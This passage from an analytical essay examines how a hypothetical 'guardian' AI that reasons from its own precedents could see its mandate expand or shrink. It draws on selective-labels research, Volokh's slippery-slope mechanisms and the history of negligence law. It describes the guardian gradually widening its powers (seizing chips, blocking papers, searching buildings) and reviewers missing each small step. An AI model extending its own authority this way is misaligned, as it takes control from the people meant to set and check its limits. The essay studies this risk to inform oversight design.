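Keeping more refusals on record helps only if they are close calls, in which the guardian examined a project carefully and decided not to act. A million decisions to leave bakeries alone would all sit near 0 and would not stop a slide at 0.6.

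Knowing that refusals are missing from its case base may not be enough for the guardian to correct for them. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) studies people who learn from records in which some decisions are more likely to appear than others. Such a record may not represent the decisions people actually made, but the paper identifies conditions under which rational observers still learn the truth in the long run. In one version of its model, the observers know whose decisions are missing. The guardian might likewise know that most of the gaps in its case base were refusals. However, a precedent is useful because of its facts, and the facts of those cases are missing too. Knowing that it once left 40 projects alone would not tell the guardian whether any of them resembled the one it was now considering.

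The mandate would shrink instead if interventions were missing from the case base. This could easily happen if the guardian's operators kept its interventions secret, for instance because describing a dangerous project would help others copy it, and left them out of the case base for the same reason. If the guardian then recorded a quarter of its interventions and all its refusals, it would end up leaving alone cases as high as 0.69.

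### When one mistake costs more than the other

The guardian can make two mistakes. It can miss a catastrophe, or it can intrude on people who posed no danger. Suppose a missed catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a needless intrusion. Let p be the probability that a project ends in catastrophe if the guardian leaves it alone, and assume that intervening always prevents this. Intervening then has the lower expected cost whenever

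p × 99 > (1 − p) × 1

which means whenever p is above 1%. On these numbers, up to 99 of every 100 interventions could be needless and the policy would still be worth having.

This doesn't by itself make the mandate drift, though it looks like a strong push towards expansion. A guardian that could estimate p and applied the 1% threshold consistently would have a wide mandate from its first day, and that mandate would not change. The stakes cause drift only if they affect how the guardian uses its precedents.

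In a footnote, Rizzo and Whitman suggest that when some cases arrive near 1 and others near 0, the outcome may depend on which side bears the burden of proof. In the calculation, this would matter most once the two boundaries were within 0.1 of each other, because every case between them would then be similar to both an intervention and a refusal. If the guardian intervenes in doubtful cases, its mandate expands to cover the rest of the gap, which is at most 0.1 of the scale as long as it still treats a past refusal as settling every weaker case.

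Using two standards of similarity has a larger effect. To avoid missing a catastrophe, the guardian might follow a past intervention in any case less than 0.1 away, but a past refusal only in cases less than 0.05 away. Refusals would then spread a quarter as fast as interventions, for the same reason that the stricter test slowed the first slide. The guardian would reach about 0.31, as if it had lost three quarters of its refusals, even though the case base contained every decision.

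The push goes the other way if intrusions count for more than missed harms. Courts face a similar choice when they decide whether to jail someone before trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that jailing someone prevents a further offence outside but seriously harms civil liberties. It quotes American guidance that any conditions of release should be the least restrictive that reasonably assure court appearance and public safety. A guardian under a similar rule would need a close match before it followed a past intervention, and its refusals would spread faster. The same could happen if people blamed it for every visible intrusion but were still there to catch what it missed.

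### Which cases come forward

Courts decide only the disputes that people bring to them. Rizzo and Whitman point out that each court sees a fraction of those disputes, and that even taken together they are a biased sample of the situations the rulings will affect. A guardian that relied on tips from the public would have the same problem. People report what frightens them, so the guardian would hear about secretive laboratories and very little about ordinary ones.

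If four out of five cases come from the upper half of the scale and the guardian records every decision, the upper boundary falls quickly at first, while the lower one barely moves because there are few mild cases. By the time the boundaries are within 0.1 of each other, the guardian is intervening at about 0.4, compared with 0.55 when cases were spread evenly.

But alarming cases can widen the mandate only to a point. The boundary moves when a case falls near it, so if nobody ever reported anything below 0.5, the guardian would never intervene below 0.5. What frightens people may change, though. Once the guardian had seized a hoard of chips, people who had never thought about warehouses might start reporting them, and lower-scoring cases would keep arriving as the boundary fell.

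Other ways of choosing cases would shrink the mandate. Suppose companies could ask the guardian in advance whether a project was acceptable. Most of those who asked would probably have little to hide, so the guardian would repeatedly decide not to intervene. If four fifths of its cases came from the lower half of the scale, it would end up leaving alone projects up to about 0.6. A company with something to gain could deliberately cause Rizzo and Whitman's slide in reverse by choosing its questions. It might submit a project slightly more dangerous than the last one the guardian had left alone, wait for the answer, and then repeat the process.

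### Interventions that remove the evidence

A judge can learn whether a defendant will return to court only by releasing him on bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses this example to describe data in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. The "labels" are the recorded outcomes that a learning system learns from.

A judge who jails someone doesn't find out what that person would have done if free, and the guardian is in a similar position. If it stops a training run three days before completion, nobody learns what the run would have produced, but if it leaves the run alone and the result is a disaster, everybody learns that it should have acted. Events can therefore show that a refusal to intervene was a mistake, but they can almost never show that an intervention was. If designers overruled a precedent whenever events proved it wrong,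 they would remove refusals and keep interventions, even though they were trying to be fair to both. An outside reviewer would have the same problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this difficulty in testing AI advice for human decision-makers, where the evaluation data come from the decision system that the new one is supposed to improve.

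In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show how badly a system can go wrong by learning only from the outcomes it sees. Their proof uses a small example that can be read as a story about a lender. Nine in ten applicants are of one type, the rest are of another, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has a single adjustable number, which starts at 0 and has a fixed maximum. At 0, the model gives both types a 50% chance of repaying. Raising the number increases the predicted chance for the rare type and lowers it for the common type by the same amount. The lender accepts anyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%.

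No applicant in this example would ever default, so if the lender could see what every applicant would have done, the best setting would be 0. But at any setting above 0, the lender rejects everyone of the common type, who make up nine tenths of applicants, and sees results only from the rare type, who all repay. Retraining on those results pushes the setting to its maximum, and the model then rates the common type as bad risks with the highest confidence it can assign.

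The example is artificial, because the model cannot represent the truth that everyone repays. The lender also turns away the same people before and after retraining, so only its confidence has grown. Greater confidence would still matter for a guardian that reasons from past cases, because a precedent that no evidence has contradicted looks like a good one to extend.

Old evidence can also lead a guardian to overestimate risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* discusses "zombie predictions", Koepke and Robinson's term for forecasts that overestimate risk because they fail to account for recent reforms. Suppose engineers found a way to make a once dangerous training technique safe. A guardian that had stopped every project using the technique would have only the old evidence, because its own interventions would prevent anyone from producing new evidence.

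Hospitals have a related problem, because treatment decisions determine whose recovery anyone gets to observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies this problem in neurological patients and, for the uncertain cases, uses experts' guesses about what would have happened under a different decision. A panel could make similar guesses about projects the guardian had stopped, which would at least make it possible to count an intervention as unnecessary. The guesses would be most useful if the panel didn't know the guardian's precedents, since otherwise it might reason from the same cases.

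Whether missing evidence widens or narrows the mandate depends on what the guardian does when it intervenes. Inspecting a project reveals whether it is dangerous, whereas stopping it leaves that unknown. Medicine has long recognized the problem of learning only from the cases that are inspected. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, estimates of how well doctors detect a disease can be wrong if only some patients get the definitive test. Similarly, a guardian that inspected only large laboratories would find all its dangerous projects there. Its decisions to leave small laboratories alone would seem better justified every year, and inspections might never spread to them.

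The range of interventions can shrink in a similar way. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes an AI system with a gate that decides which proposed actions go ahead. In the worst case, the gate blocks an action it rates as poor, so the system never gets the result it would need to correct the rating. For example, a guardian that had never tried a private warning would have no evidence that warnings work.

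One remedy in that paper is to design the gate so that every proposed action has at least a small chance of going ahead. This would be an easy way to counter contraction, since the guardian could inspect a few small laboratories at random. But to counter expansion, the guardian would have to let some projects continue that it would normally stop. Nobody would accept this for a training run at 0.95, though it might be tolerable for lecture courses.

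Even then, the results could be hard to interpret. If each course had a one in a thousand chance of leading to catastrophe, a guardian that left 50 of them alone would have a 95% chance of seeing no catastrophe. It would be nearly as likely to see none as if the courses were harmless. *Hidden Tails* (2026) concludes more generally that when people observe only some outcomes, what they have seen is compatible with a whole range of risks at the extreme end. The guardian could take a record without catastrophes as proof that it had been right to leave the courses alone, or as luck that it should not count on again.

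## Slippery-slope mechanisms beyond similarity

One decision can lead to another even when the two cases have little in common. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that others will later make decision B, which you oppose. Registering guns, for example, might lead to confiscating them because the government would then know which houses to search.

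Several of the mechanisms he describes are relevant to precedent. He had voters, legislators and judges in mind, so whether each mechanism applies to a guardian AI depends on whether the AI would provide the conditions it requires.

### What a slippery-slope argument has to show

According to Rizzo and Whitman, a slippery-slope argument has three parts: a first decision that seems acceptable, a later one that clearly isn't, and a process by which the first makes the second more likely. They call the unacceptable decision the "danger case", a term they take from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer.

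Schauer's *Slippery Slopes* (1985) separates slippery-slope arguments from the complaint that a principle is too broad. If a court's principle already covers the danger case, its defenders can always answer that complaint by offering a narrower one. This doesn't defeat a slippery-slope objection, which is about what later judges will do with the narrow principle. They might misapply it because its wording is imprecise or because they don't fully understand it. The argument therefore has to explain why people who could draw a line would fail to hold it. It also has to explain why they would slide one way rather than the other, since some slopes are slippery in both directions.

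Many slippery-slope arguments don't specify a mechanism. *Living on a Slippery Slope* argues that causal slippery-slope arguments sound suggestive even when the details are vague or absent, and that a different argument usually makes the same point better. The claim that the guardian's mandate will grow deserves this criticism until someone explains how it would grow.

### Reasons that cover more than the case

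The simplest of Volokh's mechanisms is legal effect. If the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on racist, sexist and religious epithets because they add little to political debate, a lower court might feel bound to uphold bans on profanity and flag burning, which some people would say add little too. When the guardian stopped a training run, its only stated reason was that the run made an uncontrollable AI more likely, which could likewise apply to other cases.

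A vague reason can also have this effect. If the Court upholds the ban because it does more good than harm, later judges can apply that reasoning to almost anything.

A decision can also give the decision-maker new authority. If the Court allows a ban on racist advocacy because racist ideas are wrong, it establishes that judges may decide which ideas are wrong. Other judges could then use that authority against antiwar or socialist ideas. This could matter a great deal for a guardian, because when it blocks a paper whose method it considers too dangerous, it also establishes that it may review papers. Even if the next paper were on an unrelated subject, the guardian would still claim the right to read it first.

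The legal-effect mechanism depends on recorded reasons that bind later decisions, and a guardian built on the reason model would have these. But Volokh doesn't think this mechanism is much of an argument against the first decision, because the decision's supporters can ask the court to adopt a narrower reason. The designers could likewise require the guardian to give narrow reasons, though the other mechanisms can work even then.

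### Nine judges and three rules

Suppose the Court does keep its reason narrow and says that only bigoted epithets are punishable. Volokh imagines nine judges choosing among three rules: protect all epithets, punish only bigoted ones, or punish them all. He lets the sizes of two of the groups vary. With groups of two, three and four, the judges' preferences are:

| Number of judges | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
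|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Protect all | Punish all | Punish only bigoted |
| 3 | Punish only bigoted | Protect all | Punish all |
| 4 | Punish all | Punish only bigoted | Protect all |

The two judges in the top row care most about equal treatment. They would like to protect every epithet, but they think the worst rule is one that singles some out.

The Court starts by protecting all epithets. A proposal to punish them all fails 4 to 5, but a proposal to punish only bigoted ones passes 7 to 2. A later proposal to extend the punishment to all epithets then passes 6 to 3, because the two judges who care about equal treatment now vote for it. The three judges who wanted to punish only bigoted epithets get the rule they like least, although no judge's preferences have changed.

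Five of the nine justices would still rather protect all epithets than punish them all, so a vote to return to protecting them all should pass by 5 to 4. It fails if even one of those five defers to precedent. Without that deference, the Court could cycle through the three rules indefinitely.

A single guardian with a fixed ranking can't slide like this. If it prefers a narrow rule to none, and a broad rule to the narrow one, it must also prefer the broad rule to none, so it would have adopted the broad rule at the start. The mechanism requires deciders with different rankings. A panel of nine AI models could reproduce the example exactly, but successive versions of one guardian could slide with only two rankings among them.

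For instance, the first version might seize idle chips from companies but not from universities, which it trusts. Its second choice would be to seize nothing, and its last choice to seize everything. Its replacement sees no relevant difference between the two kinds of owner. It would also like to seize nothing, but its priority is to treat them alike. Precedent requires it to keep seizing companies' chips, and the university cases are still open, so it seizes universities' chips too. The guardian now seizes everything, even though both versions preferred seizing nothing to seizing everything.

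The mechanism could work even with a single guardian that nobody ever replaced. The designers would take the place of the first version if their founding cases drew a line that the guardian found arbitrary.

Volokh thinks judges may be especially prone to this, because people expect them to give principled reasons for the distinctions they draw. Designers would probably expect the same of a guardian. A legislature can exempt universities as part of a political bargain, but a guardian that had to justify the exemption in every case might find it easier to drop it.

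### From political speech to films about adultery

Volokh suggests that American free-speech law may have developed partly in this way. By the early 1940s the Supreme Court had adopted the rule that the government may not restrict political advocacy unless the advocacy creates a "clear and present danger" of serious harm. In *Winters v. New York* (1948), the Court extended this protection to entertainment. The six justices in the majority saw no possible value to society in the magazines before them, but thought the line between informing and entertaining was too elusive to enforce.

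The Court then extended protection to speech about sex, holding in 1959 that a film could advocate the opinion that adultery is sometimes proper and that this had as much protection as advocating socialism. The political cases had not required the decision in *Winters*, which in turn did not require protection for speech about sex.

Some of the justices who began this process might have been surprised by where it led. In 1942 the Court assumed that lewd and profane speech had no protection. As late as 1951 Justice Douglas, who later voted reliably to protect speech about sex, described obscenity as "beyond the pale".

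Volokh accepts that some of the justices may have wanted the wider protection all along, and that it is often hard to tell whether a later step would have happened without the earlier one. Each extension in this example also limited what the government could do, whereas people fear that a guardian would widen its own mandate. The equivalent for a guardian would be a growing list of activities that it leaves alone.

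*Winters* also shows that a distinction can disappear because it is hard to apply. A guardian that couldn't tell which chip hoards were meant for dangerous runs might start treating them all the same. Greater intelligence would help if telling them apart took too much work, but it would help less if the owners' plans were unknown.

The judges who make the first decision could write that it should not lead to the next one, but Volokh doubts that this would achieve much. Such a sentence may not sway later judges who prefer the broader rule as fairer or easier to apply. It might not bind them either, and they could still apply the first decision's reasoning to any case the sentence doesn't mention. Designers have an advantage because they could build the guardian to treat the sentence as binding, but they would still have to think of the danger case in advance.

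### Past rulings as evidence

Someone who knows little about peyote may well assume that it is dangerous because it is illegal. Volokh calls this the "is-ought heuristic" and thinks it can be reasonable, because Congress probably consulted experts before banning the drug and most people don't have time to do so. He cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when respondents learned that Congress had enacted them.

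Court decisions can change attitudes in the same way. In 2001 Americans were debating whether the government should need a warrant to track which websites people visited. The Supreme Court had ruled 22 years earlier that the government could track dialled telephone numbers without one. Most people on both sides assumed the earlier decision was right, and argued about whether the internet was like the telephone.

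A narrow reason for a decision offers limited protection against later expansion. A later judge might be persuaded by a precedent's case for punishing epithets but not by its case for punishing only bigoted ones. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a serialized version of the article, Volokh points out that people's attitudes respond to a law's justification as they perceive it, which may be simpler than the one its drafters had in mind.

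Intellectual property law is his main example of such simplification. Copyright leaves people free to use facts and ideas. The right of publicity, which protects a person's name and likeness, doesn't apply to news or novels. Trademark law has limits of its own. Someone who looks at these laws together sees the same basic idea in all of them, that people can own words and images, but sees each limit in only one. Some courts and commentators have concluded that legislatures may create whatever intellectual property rights they like.

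The same could happen to a guardian's restraint. Suppose it intervened in ten cases and limited each intervention in a different way, for example by compensating one owner and letting another keep half the chips. A summary of those cases would contain ten interventions but only one example of each restraint.

Attitudes can also shift for a less rational reason, because a more extreme option can make an existing one look moderate. When researchers asked people to choose the better deal from a basic camera and a mid-range one, half chose the mid-range model. When they added an expensive third camera, more than two and a half times as many people chose the mid-range model as the basic one. A reviewer might find blocking a paper extreme if the most the guardian has ever done is seize chips. If the guardian later considered arresting the paper's author, blocking the paper might look like a compromise.

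Past rulings would change the guardian's own view only if it treated them as evidence of what is right. It could follow a binding precedent without believing it was right, but its designers might well want it to learn from its cases. Volokh's citizen learns from a Congress that knew more than he did, whereas the guardian would be learning from its own earlier opinions, which might contain the same mistakes.

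Suppose the guardian's own assessment gives a 30% chance that intervening in some open case is right. It then treats each similar past intervention as independent evidence that doubles the odds. One past intervention raises the chance to 46%, and three raise it to 77%. But if the second and third were decided purely by following the first, they add no information. The chance should have stayed at 46%, and the guardian would be intervening because it counted one opinion three times.

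### Steps too small to review

In a 2002 draft of the same article, Volokh says that slippery slopes are unlikely among voters or legislators who are fully rational, have unlimited time, and have "single-peaked" preferences. For three options in order, preferences are single-peaked if nobody ranks the middle option last, whereas two of the nine judges did. A guardian might come closer to meeting these conditions than a legislature does, but the people checking its work would still have limited time.

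What Volokh calls small-change tolerance can happen when a change seems too minor to examine. Most people wouldn't take the time to study a ban on a rare type of rifle that nobody they know owns. They would ignore it or go along with politicians and newspapers they usually trust, and might do the same with the next small ban. Unlike attitude change, this doesn't require anyone to come to like the result.

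In courts, small extensions of a rule can escape scrutiny. Judges on a panel can't argue over every detail, so they often defer to the colleague who drafted the opinion. Academics would rather write about a big mistake than a slight one. A judge who finds four precedents close together may accept the whole range they cover and reserve her scepticism for a decision that stands apart. Judges may also describe a rule they have just widened as though it had always been that wide, which makes the change harder for later readers to notice.

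A guardian might decide thousands of cases a day, so its reviewers would have to choose which ones to examine. If they looked only at decisions that depart noticeably from precedent, they would miss every step of the slide Rizzo and Whitman describe, because no single step was large enough to stand out.

Hiring more reviewers, or adding a second AI with unlimited patience, wouldn't help if they compared each decision only with the one before it.

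### Closing the loopholes

Volokh illustrates the last mechanism, enforcement need, with an oversight of his own. In 2001 he published an article defending cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers could wear floppy hats and large sunglasses to avoid being identified. The government would then come under pressure to fine the car's owner, regardless of who was driving. Some people who would once have thought this unfair might accept it because they didn't want offenders to go unpunished.

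He gives a similar example about marijuana, with invented numbers. Any change in the law needs 55% of the vote. A strictly enforced ban would get 50%, so it fails. A leniently enforced ban gets 60% and passes. Then 20% of voters, who had wanted no ban, decide that a widely ignored law is worse than a harsh one. With their support, strict enforcement gets 60%. A proposal to legalize marijuana again would get only 50%, so the strict ban stays.

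A guardian would probably meet this problem, because people trying to stay just outside its mandate would create the cases most likely to extend it. If it seized a hoard of 10,000 chips, other owners might start keeping 9,000 in each warehouse. These new hoards would be almost identical to the one in the precedent, and the owners' attempt to avoid the guardian would also look suspicious.

The guardian's powers could grow too. To find the smaller hoards, it might need sales records, and if owners falsified those, it might start searching buildings. Each new power would help enforce an earlier decision, without the guardian having to find that one project resembled another.

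A ban also changes the group it is enforced against. Volokh notes that banning marijuana would drive out the most law-abiding dealers and attract criminals, making the typical dealer less sympathetic. Similarly, honest companies might sell their spare chips after the first few seizures. The guardian would then deal mostly with owners who hid theirs, and could come to see every chip owner as a likely conspirator.

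This mechanism needs a decision-maker that cares whether its earlier decisions worked. Even if it decided cases by precedent, a guardian charged with preventing catastrophes would probably mind if people evaded it, whereas one that only compared new cases with old ones would have no reason to.

### Three objections

Rizzo and Whitman answer three general objections to slippery-slope arguments. One, the "automaton" objection, is that these arguments treat future decision-makers as machines that can't help doing the wrong thing. If stopping the lecture course would be a mistake, why not stop the training run now and leave the course alone later?

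They reply that a decision can change the costs and benefits of later ones, and that accepting one argument makes related arguments easier to accept. Most importantly, they reply that many people make the decisions and none of them controls the whole sequence, so there is no single "we" who will decide wisely later.

This last reply is weaker for a lone guardian, although the guardian's designers and successors may still disagree with it. Rizzo and Whitman also think that Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, could slide down some slopes if he were committed to reasoning by analogy from his past choices. The guardian has that commitment by design. In a forced case it is something like an automaton, unless it can overrule or reinterpret the precedent.

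According to the "imputation" objection, a rational decision-maker would count the bad consequences of a first step against that step, and so would never be tempted to take it. Rizzo and Whitman answer that real people often overlook distant consequences, so pointing them out can be useful. The person deciding may also gain from a decision whose bad consequences fall mostly on others.

One slippery-slope mechanism is named after the philosopher David Hume. Judges are sometimes tempted to make an exception for a sympathetic person, but they also want a reputation for following precedent. At first only the most compassionate judge makes an exception. That makes an exception less risky for the reputation of a slightly less compassionate judge, whose exception does the same for another. Eventually most judges think the law has become too lenient, yet each still has a reason to be lenient in the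 case before them. Successive versions of an AI guardian could behave similarly if their developers judged them by how far they departed from precedent. The version most eager to intervene would depart from precedent first, which would make it easier for the others to do so.

The imputation objection holds only if the decision-maker looks ahead. A guardian that decides by comparing new cases with old ones doesn't look ahead unless its designers add that ability. With it, the guardian might sometimes leave a dangerous project alone to avoid the precedent that stopping it would set. Volokh calls this kind of loss the "slippery slope inefficiency", in which people reject a good decision because they reasonably fear where it will lead.

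The "presentism" objection is that today's opinion has no reason to count for more than tomorrow's. If the guardian eventually stops a lecture course, it will presumably think that is right, and it may have learned something since it stopped the training run. Rizzo and Whitman reply that today's decision can create circumstances nobody would want, even if the later decision is sensible in those circumstances. People can also care now about which values will guide them later, and set constraints accordingly.

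The guardian's designers could easily be wrong about lecture courses, and after 10,000 cases the guardian might know better. This is the hardest objection to dismiss in its case. But being right about the danger would not give the guardian the authority to act. It could tell people what it had learned and let them decide whether to widen its mandate.

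## How far precedent has stretched in law

Courts have extended precedents for centuries, and legal scholars have traced some lines of decisions from case to case. These lines show how far the law can move when each decision relies on earlier ones. But courts also refused some extensions and, in one instance, fully abandoned the extensions they had made, so these lines don't support the idea that a guardian's mandate could only grow.

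### From a jar of poison to a car

The law professor Edward Levi used the American cases on dangerous products as a main example in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). When these cases began, the supplier of a defective product was usually liable only to the person he had a contract with. English judges had applied this rule in 1842, after a mail coach broke down and lamed its driver. The driver lost because the supplier had promised the postmaster general, not the driver, to keep the coach in good order. Lord Abinger, one of the judges, feared that if the driver could sue, every passenger and passer-by could too, with "the most absurd and outrageous consequences".

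New York's highest court made an exception ten years later. A doctor prescribed extract of dandelion, a harmless medicine, for Mary Ann Thomas, but the jar her husband bought contained belladonna, a deadly poison, and she became dangerously ill. A dealer named Winchester had sold the jar under the wrong label, and it had passed through two druggists before reaching her. In *Thomas v Winchester* (1852), Chief Judge Ruggles held Winchester liable even though he had no contract with her, because his negligence had "put human life in imminent danger".

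Ruggles also said that the exception did not cover a builder whose badly made wagon overturns and injures a stranger who has hired it. The builder owes the stranger nothing, and neither does a blacksmith owe anything to someone who hires a horse he shod badly. Another judge did not go as far as Ruggles, and agreed with the result only because a statute already made it a crime to sell belladonna without labeling it as poison.

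For the next 30 years the exception hardly grew. In *Loop v. Litchfield* (1870), a defective iron wheel had run for five years before it flew apart and killed a neighbour of the owner. The makers had pointed out the defects to the owner when he bought it. Hunt refused to hold them liable. He wrote that poison, gunpowder and loaded rifles are dangerous by nature, but an iron wheel is no more a dangerous instrument than "the common chair in which we sit". He added that the poison case rested on the idea that selling poison negligently was a crime. Ruggles had discussed the criminal law in that case, but he had stressed the danger to life. Hunt had narrowed the old reason, which Mullins calls restrictive reinterpretation.

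Three years later a steam boiler exploded in a village and damaged a neighbour's property. According to the evidence, the makers had known that it would stand near houses and shops, where an explosion could kill people. In *Losee v. Clute*, Lott nevertheless ruled for them. He relied mainly on a precedent about builders and dealt with the poison case in one sentence, saying that Hunt's opinion clearly showed it did not apply. But Hunt had written about a wheel that lasted five years, and this boiler had lasted about three months. The refusal to hold makers liable had spread by analogy, just as an intervention can. Anyone studying these cases in 1873 might have expected the exception to shrink until it covered only poison and weapons.

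The test of imminent danger began to cover more cases in 1882, with *Devlin v. Smith*. A painter named Smith had hired a builder named Stevenson to put up a 90-foot scaffold inside the dome of a county courthouse. Part of it broke, and one of Smith's workmen fell to his death while washing the wall. Unlike a weapon, a scaffold is safe when it is well made. But Judge Rapallo returned to the test of imminent danger and could hardly imagine a stronger case for it. If a jury found that Stevenson had built the scaffold carelessly, he would be liable to the dead man's family.

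Rapallo had a closer precedent as well. In an earlier case the court had held a company liable for a scaffold more than 50 feet high on the company's own land. Rapallo noted that Stevenson's scaffold stood on somebody else's land, but decided that the principle still applied. He did not overrule the two refusals. He explained that the wheel was not in itself a dangerous instrument and that the boiler case had followed the wheel case.

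Lower courts went further. The court in *Davies v. Pelham Hod Elevating Co* held that the scaffold case had overruled an earlier decision against a man injured by unsafe equipment for hoisting sugar out of a ship, although Rapallo had not mentioned that decision. Meanwhile, New York's highest court held sellers liable for an exploding bottle of aerated water and an exploding coffee urn.

Then a wheel collapsed on a Buick and threw out its owner, Donald MacPherson. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and sold the car to a dealer, who sold it to MacPherson. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), Judge Cardozo reviewed the whole line of earlier cases. Buick argued that the exception covered only things whose normal function is to injure or destroy. Cardozo replied that the scaffold and urn decisions might have extended the original rule, but "if so, this court is committed to the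 extension". The rule now covered anything reasonably certain to endanger life if made negligently. The manufacturer of such a thing had to make it carefully if he also knew that people other than the buyer would use it without testing it again.

| Product | Year | Maker or seller liable? | How the court treated the poison case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled poison | 1852 | yes | created the exception |
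| Iron wheel | 1870 | no | limited it to things dangerous by nature |
| Steam boiler | 1873 | no | set it aside, citing the wheel |
| Scaffold | 1882 | yes, if careless | applied it to something dangerous only if badly built |
| Coffee urn | 1909 | yes | applied it to an appliance for serving drinks |
| Car | 1916 | yes | applied it to anything likely to endanger life if badly made |

Ruggles had used a wagon as an example of what his exception did not cover, and 64 years later the court applied the exception to a car. Chief Judge Willard Bartlett pointed this out in his dissent from Cardozo's opinion. He argued that the car had been going only eight miles an hour, and that at that speed a bad wheel is no more dangerous on a car than on a carriage. He did not see how MacPherson could win unless the court overruled what it had said many times about carriages. He thought that if the law needed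 changing, the legislature should change it. Cardozo answered that Buick had designed the car to go 50 miles an hour, and that precedents from the days of the stagecoach did not fit modern travel.

Both sides had precedents to cite, but later judges treated the two sets differently. Cardozo considered his court committed to the extensions but confined the boiler case "to its special facts". The rules of precedent don't require this asymmetry. In Horty's models, a refusal binds in the same way as any other decision. Precedent allowed the court to extend the exception, but the judges wanted to extend it because of their view of what the law was for. Cardozo wrote that the principle covers whatever "the needs of life in a developing civilization" require it to cover. A guardian that treated its successes as binding and its refusals as special cases would show the same bias, and its designers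 might first notice it in how it cited its own decisions.

### England adopts a broad principle, then a brake

In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the New York cases in *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a dispute over a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. A friend had bought the drink for May Donoghue, so she had no contract with anyone over it. The judges ruled by three to two that the manufacturer owed her a duty of care. Lord Macmillan, one of the three, called the poison case a sound decision and cited the Buick case as an advance on it.

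Another of the three, Lord Atkin, put the duty more broadly. He said people must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours, meaning anyone so closely affected by an act that the person doing it ought to have them in mind. Lord Buckmaster dissented, asking, "If one step, why not fifty?" He argued that if such a duty existed for ginger beer, it would have to cover every manufactured article, and he saw no reason why it should not cover a house.

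The House of Lords took the next large step in *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, decided in 1963. An advertising agency had asked a bank whether one of the bank's customers could pay its debts, and lost money by relying on the favourable answer. The judges drew on Atkin's idea of a duty outside contract, which he had applied to injuries caused by products, and held that a careless statement could make the speaker liable for a purely financial loss. The bank itself was not liable because it had disclaimed responsibility.

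In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise slipped away at night while their guards slept, and damaged a yacht. The judges held that the Home Office could be liable for damage its guards had not done, because it was supposed to be controlling the offenders. Lord Reid said that the courts ought to apply Atkin's principle unless there was some justification for excluding a case.

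*Anns v Merton* (decided in 1977, reported in 1978) concerned a block of flats whose walls had cracked because the foundations were too shallow. The leaseholders blamed the local council, whose inspectors should have checked the foundations. Lord Wilberforce drew a general test from the three earlier decisions. A court should first ask whether the parties were close enough for the defendant to foresee that carelessness would probably cause damage. If so, the defendant owed a duty of care unless the court found a reason to cancel or limit it. He said that a claimant no longer had to show that the facts fitted those of an earlier case.

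The House of Lords had thus extended liability to a house 45 years after Buckmaster warned about houses. Analogy explains only part of that expansion. Each of the earlier judges compared the new facts with the old ones, even when he also cited a principle. Wilberforce used the accumulated cases to justify a presumption in favour of liability, after which courts no longer needed a close precedent to find it. A guardian would do the equivalent if it reviewed its decisions about the training run, the chips and the paper, concluded that they all rested on foreseeable danger, and from then on intervened against anything foreseeably dangerous unless it found a reason not to.

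Judges in other countries objected and proposed relying more on analogy. In *Sutherland Shire Council v Heyman* (1985), the High Court of Australia ruled against a couple who had bought a house with inadequate foundations and sued the council that approved the plans. Justice Brennan rejected the presumption in *Anns* because it massively extended liability, with only indefinable considerations to restrain it. He thought the law should instead develop new categories of negligence "incrementally and by analogy with established categories".

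The House of Lords adopted Brennan's approach in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), where Lord Bridge quoted him with approval. A company had bought shares in an electronics business, relying on audited accounts that reported a profit when there had been a loss. The House held that the auditors owed no duty to investors who used the accounts in this way. Besides foreseeable harm, a duty required a close relationship between the parties, and imposing it had to be fair, just and reasonable. Later that year, in *Murphy v Brentwood* (reported in 1991 and usually dated to then), the Lords heard another case about a cracked house whose bad foundations a council had approved. Seven judges sat instead of the usual five, and they overruled *Anns*.

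These judges trusted step-by-step analogy to restrain the law, while Rizzo and Whitman describe it as a way to slide from one end of a scale to the other. The two views are compatible because they compare analogy with different alternatives. Analogy changes the law more slowly than a presumption that every foreseeable harm creates a duty, but a fixed rule would not change the law at all. Brennan's method limits how far the law can move in one decision, but the law can still move a long way over many decisions.

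The English retreat also depended on more than small steps, since small steps forward from *Anns* would have left it in place. The House of Lords had to overrule *Anns*, and could do so only because it had announced in 1966 that it would no longer always treat its own past decisions as binding. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), Lord Reed explained that judges facing a new kind of case look for the closest analogies and also weigh the reasons for and against liability. A guardian that only looked for its closest precedent would leave out that weighing.

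The same decision shows where this check doesn't apply. Police officers had knocked over Mrs Robinson, who was 76, while trying to arrest a suspected drug dealer in a busy street. Lower courts had come to read *Caparo* as requiring judges to ask in every negligence claim whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. Lord Reed said that this was a mistake. The law had long held people liable for carelessly injuring others by their own acts, so Mrs Robinson won without the court reopening the question of fairness. This makes good sense for claims like hers, but it means that judges ask whether an extension is justified mainly when they first make it, and later courts then apply the settled category.

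Judges had also stretched *Caparo* itself. The decision was meant to send courts back to established categories, but they came to treat it as a general formula, and the Supreme Court did not say so until 28 years after the decision. If the guardian's designers gave it a founding case about restraint, they would have to check how it was using that case years later, just as they would check its interventions.

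### A government office that follows its own precedents

Courts decide disputes between other people, but a guardian would rule on its own powers. Its closest parallel may therefore be the Office of Legal Counsel, whose lawyers in the US Justice Department advise the president on what the law allows. The office's *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018) explains why the president could bomb Syria without asking Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war. The office had to rely on historical practice because few courts have ruled on such questions. It quoted its own observation from 1970 that judicial precedents on them were "virtually non-existent".

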